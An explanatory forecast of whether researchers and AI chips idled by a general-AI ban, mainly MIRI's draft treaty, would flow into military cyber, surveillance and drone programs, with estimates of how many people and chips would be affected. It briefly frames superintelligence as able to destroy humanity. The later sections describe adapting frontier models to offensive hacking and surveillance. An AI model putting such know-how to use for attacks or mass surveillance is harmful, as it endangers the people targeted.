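# Whether Talent and Compute Idled by a General-AI Ban Would Flow into Defense Programs

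## What would a ban on general AI stop, and what would stay legal?

A general-AI ban is a law or treaty that stops the development of more capable general AI and leaves narrow AI legal. General AI means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as today's frontier language models and their successors. Narrow AI means systems for one task or domain, such as software that recognizes vehicles in drone video. Since 2023, several groups that fear losing control of very capable AI have drafted such bans, but no government has adopted one. The drafts cover in great detail which computations to forbid and how to catch violators, but cover in much less detail where the people and machines would go afterwards. They might go to defense programs, meaning military and intelligence work on weapons, cyber operations and surveillance, in government or at contractors.

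Suppose a ban takes effect in the month when a frontier lab had planned its next big training run. The lab still needs chips to serve its existing models to customers, but the chips it had reserved for the new run are idle, and the researchers and engineers who would have designed that run can no longer legally do that work. The defense ministry has money, vacancies and a list of narrow systems it wants. How many of the lab's people and chips end up there, and how soon, depends first on what the ban forbids, since the ministry can openly hire only for work that is still legal.

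Most ban designs focus on restricting training and leave inference largely alone. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs improve, while inference is running a finished model. Both use compute, or computing power, which in this report mostly means AI chips in data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. They compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

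### The most detailed draft

The fullest draft of such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff expect superhuman AI to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles for a coalition led jointly by the US and China. They aim to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would rather limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, so they limit compute instead.

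The table lists the limits and the time each run would take on a small cluster and a large one. The times are based on the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
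| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over two years | Over 28 hours |

The agreement sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of models that already exist when it starts. Without this ceiling, a lab could keep improving a finished frontier model.

These ceilings are below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts about 30 models above 10^25. Any frontier lab's next flagship training run would therefore be far over the legal limit.

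For a training run in the middle band, the developer must report the run in advance and hand over all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on a whitelist that the coalition's technical body maintains. That body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

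Separate rules for chips require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility, a data center where inspectors check that the chips do no banned work. Owners keep their chips, and large data centers stay where they are. Inspectors may use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs. They may also restrict the bandwidth between chips, because training with current methods needs far more of it than inference does. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Otherwise existing models keep running, and Scher and colleagues mention ChatGPT as a service that could continue.

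The research rules would affect researchers most. Article VIII restricts work on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training methods that spread a run across many sites or evade the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and better AI chip designs. Under the same article, application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks.

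These rules separate general from narrow AI less cleanly than the phrase "general-AI ban" suggests. The training limits make no reference to generality, so a vehicle-recognition model of 2×10^24 FLOP would be as illegal as a chatbot of that size, unless the technical body granted one of the exemptions that the draft foresees for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. A modest general model below the ceiling is legal with approval, but models under the ceiling could become more capable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that pace, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP about a year after DeepSeek-V3's release. This trend is one reason the draft restricts research and lets officials lower the thresholds.

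Under the ban, frontier researchers could not lawfully invent better general methods, but they could still apply known methods to particular problems. It is unclear whether the ban would cover the software that turns a finished model into a working agent. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, but the commentary on Article VIII would extend the prohibition to advances in inference algorithms. A good deal of military interest in existing models would depend on how a regulator interpreted these provisions.

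### Weapons and military data centers

None of the draft agreement's fifteen articles limits AI weapons, AI surveillance or offensive cyber tools as such. Scher and colleagues do list war, large cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, and Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities used to pursue superintelligence. An appendix comes closest to such a limit. It describes one hypothetical way governments might work up to the full agreement, starting with a declaration by the United States and China that includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The articles do not include this pledge.

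Narrow military AI is legal by default. The list of encouraged research sounds civilian, but it ends with "other specialized applications", which describes a model that steers a drone about as well as one that reads X-rays.

Under the draft's general rules, a defense program could run any existing general model on as many chips as it could get into a monitored facility. It could also adapt such a model to its own data or train its own narrow models without asking permission, up to 10^22 FLOP.

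A military training run above 10^22 FLOP would need foreign inspection, which civilian developers would mind much less. An American targeting model trained with 10^23 FLOP, for example, would need a Chinese inspector to sign off on site, after the coalition's technical body had been given supervised access to the training data. That body must also share what it learns about declared runs with both governments. The draft provides for logged access, on-site review and protection of classified data, but it is hard to imagine the US defense department or the Chinese military accepting such inspection for a weapon it cared about. An exemption would not solve the problem, since either government can veto one. Armed forces would more likely keep their training runs under 10^22 FLOP and use the rest of their compute for inference.

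Inspections of military sites would be less intrusive. Article VII requires the technical body to vary its methods with a facility's likely use for AI and its sensitivity for national security. More sensitive facilities might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers, and that some of these exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI. The armed forces and agencies would still have to show that these sites are not doing banned work. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

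This creates some incentive to move chips to military sites or to reclassify a commercial site as sensitive. But the same commentary suggests closer monitoring of large data centers that once trained frontier models, because they could most easily do so again. A former frontier data center under military control would qualify for both treatments, and the draft has no rule for which prevails.

Under the draft, the owner of the chips must give 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval, which is presumed for sales within member countries. As written, the draft would not require notice or approval if a ministry rented the chips without moving them.

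### The version that accompanies the book

An earlier version of the treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same compute thresholds and 16-chip limit, although a note to its *Article II* describes 16 chips as twice the limit that the book called clearly safe. The two versions differ in who decides and in how much research they cover.

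*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives authority to a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. Under *Article IV*, a developer reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though the agency may extend that period. The draft doesn't require sign-off by American and Chinese inspectors and has no whitelist of techniques, and the agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. A defense ministry would find these terms easier to accept. However, while the book version varies its checks with national-security sensitivity, it doesn't promise to give foreign inspectors less access, as the later version does.

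The book version's research ban is wider. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable, or cheaper to develop, deploy or use. It also covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no clause that protects application-specific work. The definition of frontier methods includes model architectures, optimizers and data preparation, so a researcher who moved to a weapons contractor and found a better architecture for drone vision might well have broken the treaty. The book version would therefore make it easier to do medium-sized military training runs but riskier to hire inventive researchers.

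### Other designs

Other proposals would idle different resources. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP. It explicitly covers the military, which the MIRI draft does only by implication. The ban on use matters more for chips, because it would shut down the larger existing models as well as new training. Data centers would lose much of their inference work, and a defense program that took them over could not lawfully run those larger models either. Smaller military systems would remain legal, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP.

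Miotti's treaty would also ban human-level AI outright, but it has no research restrictions like MIRI's, so many researchers could still work legally on general AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute does not pause AI development by itself, since better data and algorithms keep making capped models more capable. A lab subject only to a compute cap would have good reason to keep its best algorithm researchers, so it would release fewer of them to defense ministries or other employers.

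ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, along with monitoring of the chips and models that could lead to it. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* suggests sanctions or trade embargoes against countries that build general-purpose AI into military command and control. This would limit one military use but would not restrict narrow targeting systems, and the proposal is too general to show how much training it would stop.

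The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, proposes a slowdown at the mild end of the range. According to Axios' *First look* at the plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence to 2040, while companies in several countries continue to scale up slowly. The group's announcement of the plan, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. In their account, countries trade permits for compute growth, AI keeps improving into the mid-2030s, and the pause comes only when AI outperforms top human experts. Little would fall idle for long under such a plan, so an international agreement on AI need not put anyone out of work.

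### Three cases

Who imposes the stop matters as much as its text. Three cases recur in the rest of the forecast.

The *treaty case* is a verified agreement between the United States and China similar to the one MIRI proposes. Both armed forces face the same limits, and each government has some assurance that the other is not secretly training a stronger general model. This removes one motive for a military buildup. The two countries can still compete in drones, targeting and cyber operations, and some of their rivalry over general AI could shift there. Foreign inspectors make large military training runs awkward, as described above.

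In the *one-country case*, a single government bans general AI at home while its rivals continue developing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. After that, the country with the ban would face a rival with better general models. Its defense ministry would have a stronger reason than in the other two cases to try to compensate with whatever AI remained legal, and no foreign inspectors would stop it. The legislature might also exempt the armed forces from the ban, in which case frontier researchers could continue much the same work under military control. Such an exemption would probably affect how much talent and compute moved into defense more than any threshold in the law would.

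The *company pause* is voluntary, and a small example is under way. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment, and that its current models stayed on sale.

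Those people changed projects without changing employers, as one would expect when a company still has revenue, plans to resume within weeks and would be badly hurt if its staff left. This is weak evidence about a ban with no end date, because the lab would have no next run to keep people for. But it suggests that idle researchers go first to other work inside the same firm, so a forecast should not count everyone whose project stops as available for hire.

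### Has anyone forecast the flow into defense?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued for or against the idea that idled talent and compute would move into defense programs, and none of the ban designs above includes an estimate of how much would. Scher and colleagues foresee that the agreement could put technical experts out of work, and they mention the Western-funded center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. They worry that unemployed experts would return to banned AI research, but they do not discuss a move into lawful weapons work, which would not breach the agreement.

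The nearest argument about displacement comes from Leahy and Alfour, who oppose a US-only ban on new data centers. They argue that companies that could not build data centers would "simply put this money and talent towards building ASI [artificial superintelligence] in other ways", by working on better algorithms, getting more out of existing facilities, or moving abroad. Their argument concerns other ways to pursue the same goal and does not directly address defense.

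Applying the substitution argument to defense takes two further inferences. The first is that a treaty like MIRI's would close off the substitutes Leahy and Alfour have in mind, because it restricts algorithm research and applies abroad. The second is that the people and chips would then have to serve a different goal. Defense is one lawful option, but so are self-driving cars, drug discovery, industrial robots and selling access to existing models, which a frontier lab already does. The substitution argument supports the claim that people and chips would move somewhere, but not that defense would outbid the alternatives.

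In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the safety organization FAR.AI, Mark Beall distinguishes the familiar contest between great powers, which use AI as a new instrument, from a race toward superintelligence that pits humanity against its own creations. Beall writes, "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second." A government that took this view could sign a general-AI ban while expanding its military AI programs without contradicting itself, so it is plausible that governments would want the idled people and chips. Beall does not estimate how many would move into defense programs.

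## How many people and how much computing power would a ban idle?

A ban would free only some of the people and chips that the frontier labs employ and rent today, because much of the labs' work would stay legal. Defense ministries would have to compete with civilian employers and customers for those it did free.

### The people

Estimates of the number of frontier researchers are rough. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025) put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 1,000 or 2,000. Including hardware companies and the rest of the AI industry, the count was about 100,000. Scher was estimating how many people inspectors would have to track, so an order of magnitude was enough.

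The smaller figure looks low for 2026 if it is meant to cover every engineer who works on a frontier model. Anthropic's spending allows a crude check. Epoch AI, which collects data on the AI industry, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for inference, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff. If two thirds of that last sum was pay, at an average of $700,000 per person, Anthropic employed about 2,800 people. If half of them were technical, this one lab would account for most of Scher's total. The average pay and the technical share are guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

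Chinese labs would probably add fewer people. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their staff costs when they went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI's figures for the two total about $210 million a year. At an assumed $150,000 per employee, that would pay for about 1,400 employees of all kinds.

A reasonable range for the number of frontier researchers worldwide in late 2026 is therefore 2,000 to 10,000. The low end is Scher's upper figure. The high end comes from assuming that the five largest American labs average about as many technical staff as Anthropic, then adding the Chinese labs and a year of hiring.

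A ban like MIRI's would stop the work of perhaps 50% to 70% of them. It would affect the people who design training runs, invent model architectures and develop general training methods. Engineers who keep existing models running, build products on them or secure them against theft would keep their jobs, as would most safety researchers.

Many of the others would not reach the job market quickly. Scher imagines OpenAI announcing that it will do no more frontier training and "only work on product", and former lab researchers founding startups that build things the treaty allows. Anthropic's reassignment of staff during its six-week pause fits that picture. At least one lab has the money to keep its people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share-offering documents, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion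 in the first half of 2026. That is many times its non-compute spending in 2025, although the company faces enormous compute bills.

Civilian employers outside the labs are a much larger market. If Scher's estimate of 100,000 is about right, the wider AI industry has at least ten times as many technical workers as the frontier labs, though a ban would also hurt some of those firms, including chip designers. Trading firms want similar mathematical and programming skills, and universities could take some people at much lower pay.

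The ratio of idled researchers to idled chips could also change before a ban. Scher warns that AI systems might come to do most AI research, and Mowshowitz describes reaching that point as Anthropic's core business plan. If a lab had already automated its research, a ban would idle many chips but comparatively few researchers.

### The chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the computing power in operation. The table gives estimates for each lab, taken from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

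| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, but that figure is already out of date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, cumulative sales would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Some labs are growing faster. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing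 by 4x per year*. If the five labs' combined computing power grew between 2.6-fold and fourfold, they would have about 15 to 25 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

How much of the labs' computing power a ban would idle depends on what they use it for. Their chips handle final training runs, experiments (smaller runs that test ideas for the next model) and inference for customers. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments and other research rather than final runs. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The two Chinese labs had few customers and spent a higher share on research and training, about 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

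The research rules in MIRI's draft would therefore probably idle more chips than its ceiling on training runs would. A ban on large runs alone would let a lab continue most of its experiments, which would stop only if the ban also restricted research into general methods.

The share that goes to inference has probably risen since 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company needed chips to serve its customers. If research and training now take 40% to 60% of the five labs' compute, a ban like MIRI's would stop the work of 6 to 15 million H100-equivalents. A ban on using large models, such as Miotti's, could idle nearly all of the labs' chips.

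### Would existing models absorb the idle chips?

The quickest new use for training chips is inference. Labs use much the same chips for both, so a lab could start serving more customers without moving any hardware.

In the first half of 2026, customers wanted more inference than they could get. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while demand for its coding assistant surged. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30%. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which user nl posted to an industry forum, reports that prices rose even for Hopper chips, the H100's generation, which were by then almost two generations old. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as greater than supply.

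In spring 2026, the lab that is now SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 site (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. The companies made this deal without a government having to find a new use for the chips. After a ban, though, a tenant like Anthropic would want such a site only for inference and would probably pay less.

It is harder to estimate how long the shortage would last once 6 to 15 million more chips became available. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of world supply at the end of 2025, could run a large open model at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much text the model must read for each request. Its estimates of demand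 run from 200 million to 4 billion. The ranges overlap too much to show whether the world was short of inference at the time, and rising prices are better evidence that it was.

Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, so demand grew 2.9 times relative to supply each year. If half of a lab's compute is for research, moving that half to inference doubles what the lab can serve. Customers would use up the extra capacity in about eight months at those growth rates. Li has since found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would extend that to about eleven months.

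But a ban would probably slow the growth in demand. People have been buying more tokens partly because each new model could do more, and under a ban the models would improve little. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans calls the situation transitory, attributing the early 2026 shortage to sudden success in "really just one use case, software development" and noting that a trillion dollars or more of new data centers is on the way. If demand grew only threefold a year after a ban while supply kept growing 3.4-fold, there would not be enough work for the idle chips until their owners cut orders for new ones.

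Owners would probably cut those orders within a few quarters. Many firms have also barely begun to use existing models, so demand could keep rising for a while without better ones. Inference seems more likely than not to absorb most of the idle chips within a year, but a two-year glut would not be surprising.

### Other civilian uses

Training narrow AI could use fewer chips than its range of applications suggests. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP limits a training run to about 280,000 H100-hours. Six million idle H100-equivalents could complete more than 500 such runs a day, several times the total number of larger runs completed worldwide by mid-2025. Drug discovery, robotics and self-driving cars also need chips for simulation, experiments and running finished models, but these fields would have to grow enormously to replace the demand from frontier training.

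Advertising is a bigger outlet for idled chips. Recommender systems, which choose which posts and ads people see, already run on large numbers of AI chips. Meta divided its AI compute about evenly between these systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. Google also uses chips for recommendations, and rents out many more through its cloud business. The labs inside these two companies account for about 40% of the five labs' compute, so much of the idled compute would belong to companies with other profitable uses for it.

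Scientists want chips but have little money. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that rising costs could price researchers out. They could use more chips if a glut lowered prices or if a government bought chip time for them. Some of their demand is for existing general models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialized tools such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. Safety research could also use some chips, but it would probably absorb a larger share of the idle people than of the idle hardware.

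Idled researchers could continue their work abroad only in countries the ban did not cover. If only one country imposed a ban, its researchers could leave far more easily than its chips could be moved. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. After an American ban, foreign labs would be eager to hire researchers but short of chips for them to use. Huawei's large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A treaty covering both the United States and China would remove most of these opportunities abroad, leaving more people at home for civilian and military employers to compete over.

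### What an idle data center costs its owner

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When a lab stops training, the first question is therefore who keeps paying for the chips it rented.

If a lab's compute contracts survive the ban, the lab still has to pay for them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it has on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a figure of $441 billion for the company's commitments. A lab with bills this large could not leave its chips idle for long, so it would sell inference at a discount or sublet the chips to whoever could pay.

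If the ban releases the lab from its contracts, the loss falls on the data center's owner. The largest owners have other income, but less to spare than they once had. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. A specialist such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to several frontier labs, would have less income from other business. Owners who borrowed to build a data center would still owe interest if no one rented it.

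After a ban, chip owners would do better to cut prices than to switch their chips off. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts with its share of the servers and networking, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With an assumed 30% added for cooling and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about 15 cents an hour. Large customers paid around $2 an hour for that much computing in 2024. Rent of 50 cents an hour would more than cover the electricity, though it might not cover the owner's debt. A glut would therefore lead mainly to low prices and bankruptcies, and relatively few data centers would shut down. Low prices would attract civilian users, but defense programs would also pay less for the chips.

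Waiting for a better tenant is expensive too, because chips lose value as newer ones improve. Epoch AI reports that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so a given amount of computing becomes about 24% cheaper each year. Developers typically publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. On this trend in computing prices, a data center left empty for six months would lose about 13% of its chips' value, in addition to the missing rent. A shortage could slow the decline, since the rising Hopper prices of 2026 show that scarcity can outweigh obsolescence. MIRI's draft could also slow it by restricting the design of better AI chips, which would leave fewer new chips to compete with existing ones. Debt would put more pressure on owners to find a tenant quickly than depreciation would.

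### Low and high estimates

The table gives estimates of how many people and chips would lack civilian work six months after a ban like MIRI's took effect. People count if their project has stopped and neither their lab nor another civilian employer has given them a job they want to keep. Chips count if no civilian user is paying enough to cover their running costs and the interest on their purchase price.

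The low column assumes that demand for existing models stays strong and that labs keep most of their researchers, leaving a tenth of the affected people and chips idle. The high column assumes that demand flattens while chips already on order keep arriving, leaving half of the affected chips without adequate civilian work. It also assumes that labs short of money lay off staff, leaving 30% of the affected people looking for work. These percentages are judgments, and reaching the high figures in both rows would require most things to go badly for civilian AI at once.

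| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers worldwide, late 2026 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Researchers whose work the ban stops | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| **Researchers left without civilian work** | **100** | **2,100** |
| H100-equivalents at the five largest labs, end of 2026 | 15 million | 25 million |
| H100-equivalents whose work the ban stops | 6 million | 15 million |
| **H100-equivalents left without civilian work** | **0.6 million** | **7.5 million** |

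## Which weapons, cyber and surveillance work could frontier researchers do?

Most researchers who lost civilian work to a ban could be useful to a defense program, but how soon would depend on the field. Cyber operations require nearly the same skills as frontier lab work, while drones and missiles require many skills that a lab doesn't have.

### What frontier researchers are good at

Building a frontier model takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them. Some engineers keep tens of thousands of chips working together on one training run for weeks. Others build data pipelines, the software that collects, filters and formats training data. Evaluation teams write tests to find out what a finished model can do and where it fails. Inference engineers make models answer quickly and cheaply on a given chip, for example by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

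Defense programs would probably want reinforcement learning most. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 this way, in a stage separate from the earlier training that gives a model its broad knowledge. Its engineers ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and used one recipe to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. A team could make a specialist for a military task in much the same way if it had suitable practice tasks and a reliable way to score them. Both are plentiful in some military fields and almost absent in others.

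Running very large training jobs would be the least useful skill, because narrow military systems need much smaller runs and the ban would forbid large ones.

The table matches these skills to four fields. The times are judgments, counted from the day a person has both a security clearance and access to the data.

| Field | Useful at once | To learn | Missing | Time to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
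| Cyber operations | Reinforcement learning, coding agents, evaluation | How real networks and their defenders behave | Knowledge of targets | 1–3 months |
| Surveillance and intelligence analysis | Data pipelines, language and image models | What analysts need, how sources mislead | Classified data, confirmed answers | 3–6 months |
| Drones and missiles | Vision models, fast inference | Sensors, flight control, jamming | Field data, test ranges | 1–2 years |
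| Planning and command | Language-model agents, simulation | Military procedure | Experienced officers, a way to score plans | 6–12 months for a prototype worth testing |

### Cyber operations

Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) points out that the internet offers a huge variety of software to practice on, and that checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. A lab that trains its models to write and repair code already has most of the infrastructure needed to train them to hack, such as isolated computers where models can run programs.

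Evaluation skills carry over too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on expert-built simulated networks. One network in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has about 20 computers, and attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Someone who had trained models only on such networks would have to learn how real ones differ, mostly from people at intelligence agencies and security firms.

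A few frontier engineers are reportedly doing this work already. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarizes a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying. They help it use and customize Claude Mythos, a general model exceptionally good at hacking. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers assist in live operations. CPO Magazine quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who finds the arrangement unremarkable because contractors with clearances have always worked beside the operators in such programs.

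These engineers still work for Anthropic, so their posting is poor evidence that researchers would leave a lab for the government. But it suggests that a cyber program can make good use of a few frontier staff. Even the low estimate of 100 researchers without civilian work is more than 16 times the size of that team.

Agencies would have plenty of work for frontier researchers, because a general model works better once someone has adapted it to the environment where it is used. When the security company Palo Alto Networks used frontier models to search its own products for flaws, the false-alarm rate was about 30%. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

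### Surveillance and intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more images, recordings and messages than their analysts can review. Much of the work of a lab's data teams is turning huge, messy collections into something a model can use, so their skills fit this task well. Armed forces already have systems for it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the American Project Maven and Israel's Lavender among deployed systems that help with targeting and summarize reports.

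Existing general models may be able to do some surveillance work without special training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used ordinary Claude models, not the more capable Mythos class. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how well such surveillance usually works. Still, a state agency with its own data and a willing supplier could presumably do more than outsiders whom the supplier was trying to stop.

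The main obstacle is access to data. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) lists AI experts, relevant data and chip manufacturing as the key resources for autonomous weapons, and much the same applies to surveillance. A ban would make experts and chips easier to get, but the agencies' data would stay classified. A newcomer without a clearance could build a search tool on public data and hand it to cleared staff, who would adapt it to the classified data. This is slow because the newcomer, who understands the tool, can't see how it fails on that data.

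Scoring a model's answers is also harder than in hacking. Analysts often never find out whether they identified the right person or guessed a government's intentions correctly, so there are fewer confirmed answers to train a model on.

### Drones and missiles

A frontier researcher could probably train a model within days to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs, but getting it to work on a drone in a war would take much longer.

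Computing power is one constraint. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported in 2024 that it tracks targets with an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computing module. Nvidia's H100 data-center chip can do several hundred times as many operations per second. Inference engineers know how to shrink models, but they usually do it to serve many customers from a cooled data center. A drone has to process each camera frame in a fraction of a second on battery power.

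Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, which stops it from sending a difficult image to a bigger model elsewhere, and may also block satellite positioning. Frontier researchers would need help from radio and flight-control engineers, whose training has little in common with theirs. Missiles pose similar problems, but their higher speeds leave less time to correct a mistake.

Vision models can also fail when the surroundings change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest images and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Even a model trained on many landscapes may do badly in the tropics if its developers tested and tuned it only in temperate Europe. Evaluation staff at AI labs know such failures well, but they can run thousands of tests on a chatbot overnight, whereas weapons testing takes aircraft, people and suitable weather. Before the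 US Army chose the defense company Anduril in October 2025 to supply fire control against drones, it compared competing systems in "a realistic operational environment", according to an officer quoted in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025).

Anduril had already found a way to get frontier expertise without hiring researchers. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with OpenAI to defend against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the resulting system could help detect and respond to attacks in real time. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), which carries the companies' own text, also mentions Anduril's defense hardware and its Lattice software.

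The announcement describes aims, so it doesn't show how well the system worked. But the division of labor makes sense, because OpenAI knew how to train models and Anduril had the data, the hardware and the military customers. An established contractor could probably put idled researchers to work in the same way, and much sooner than a new company could. Researchers with experience in robotics or driverless cars would be more useful to it than those who had worked only on language models.

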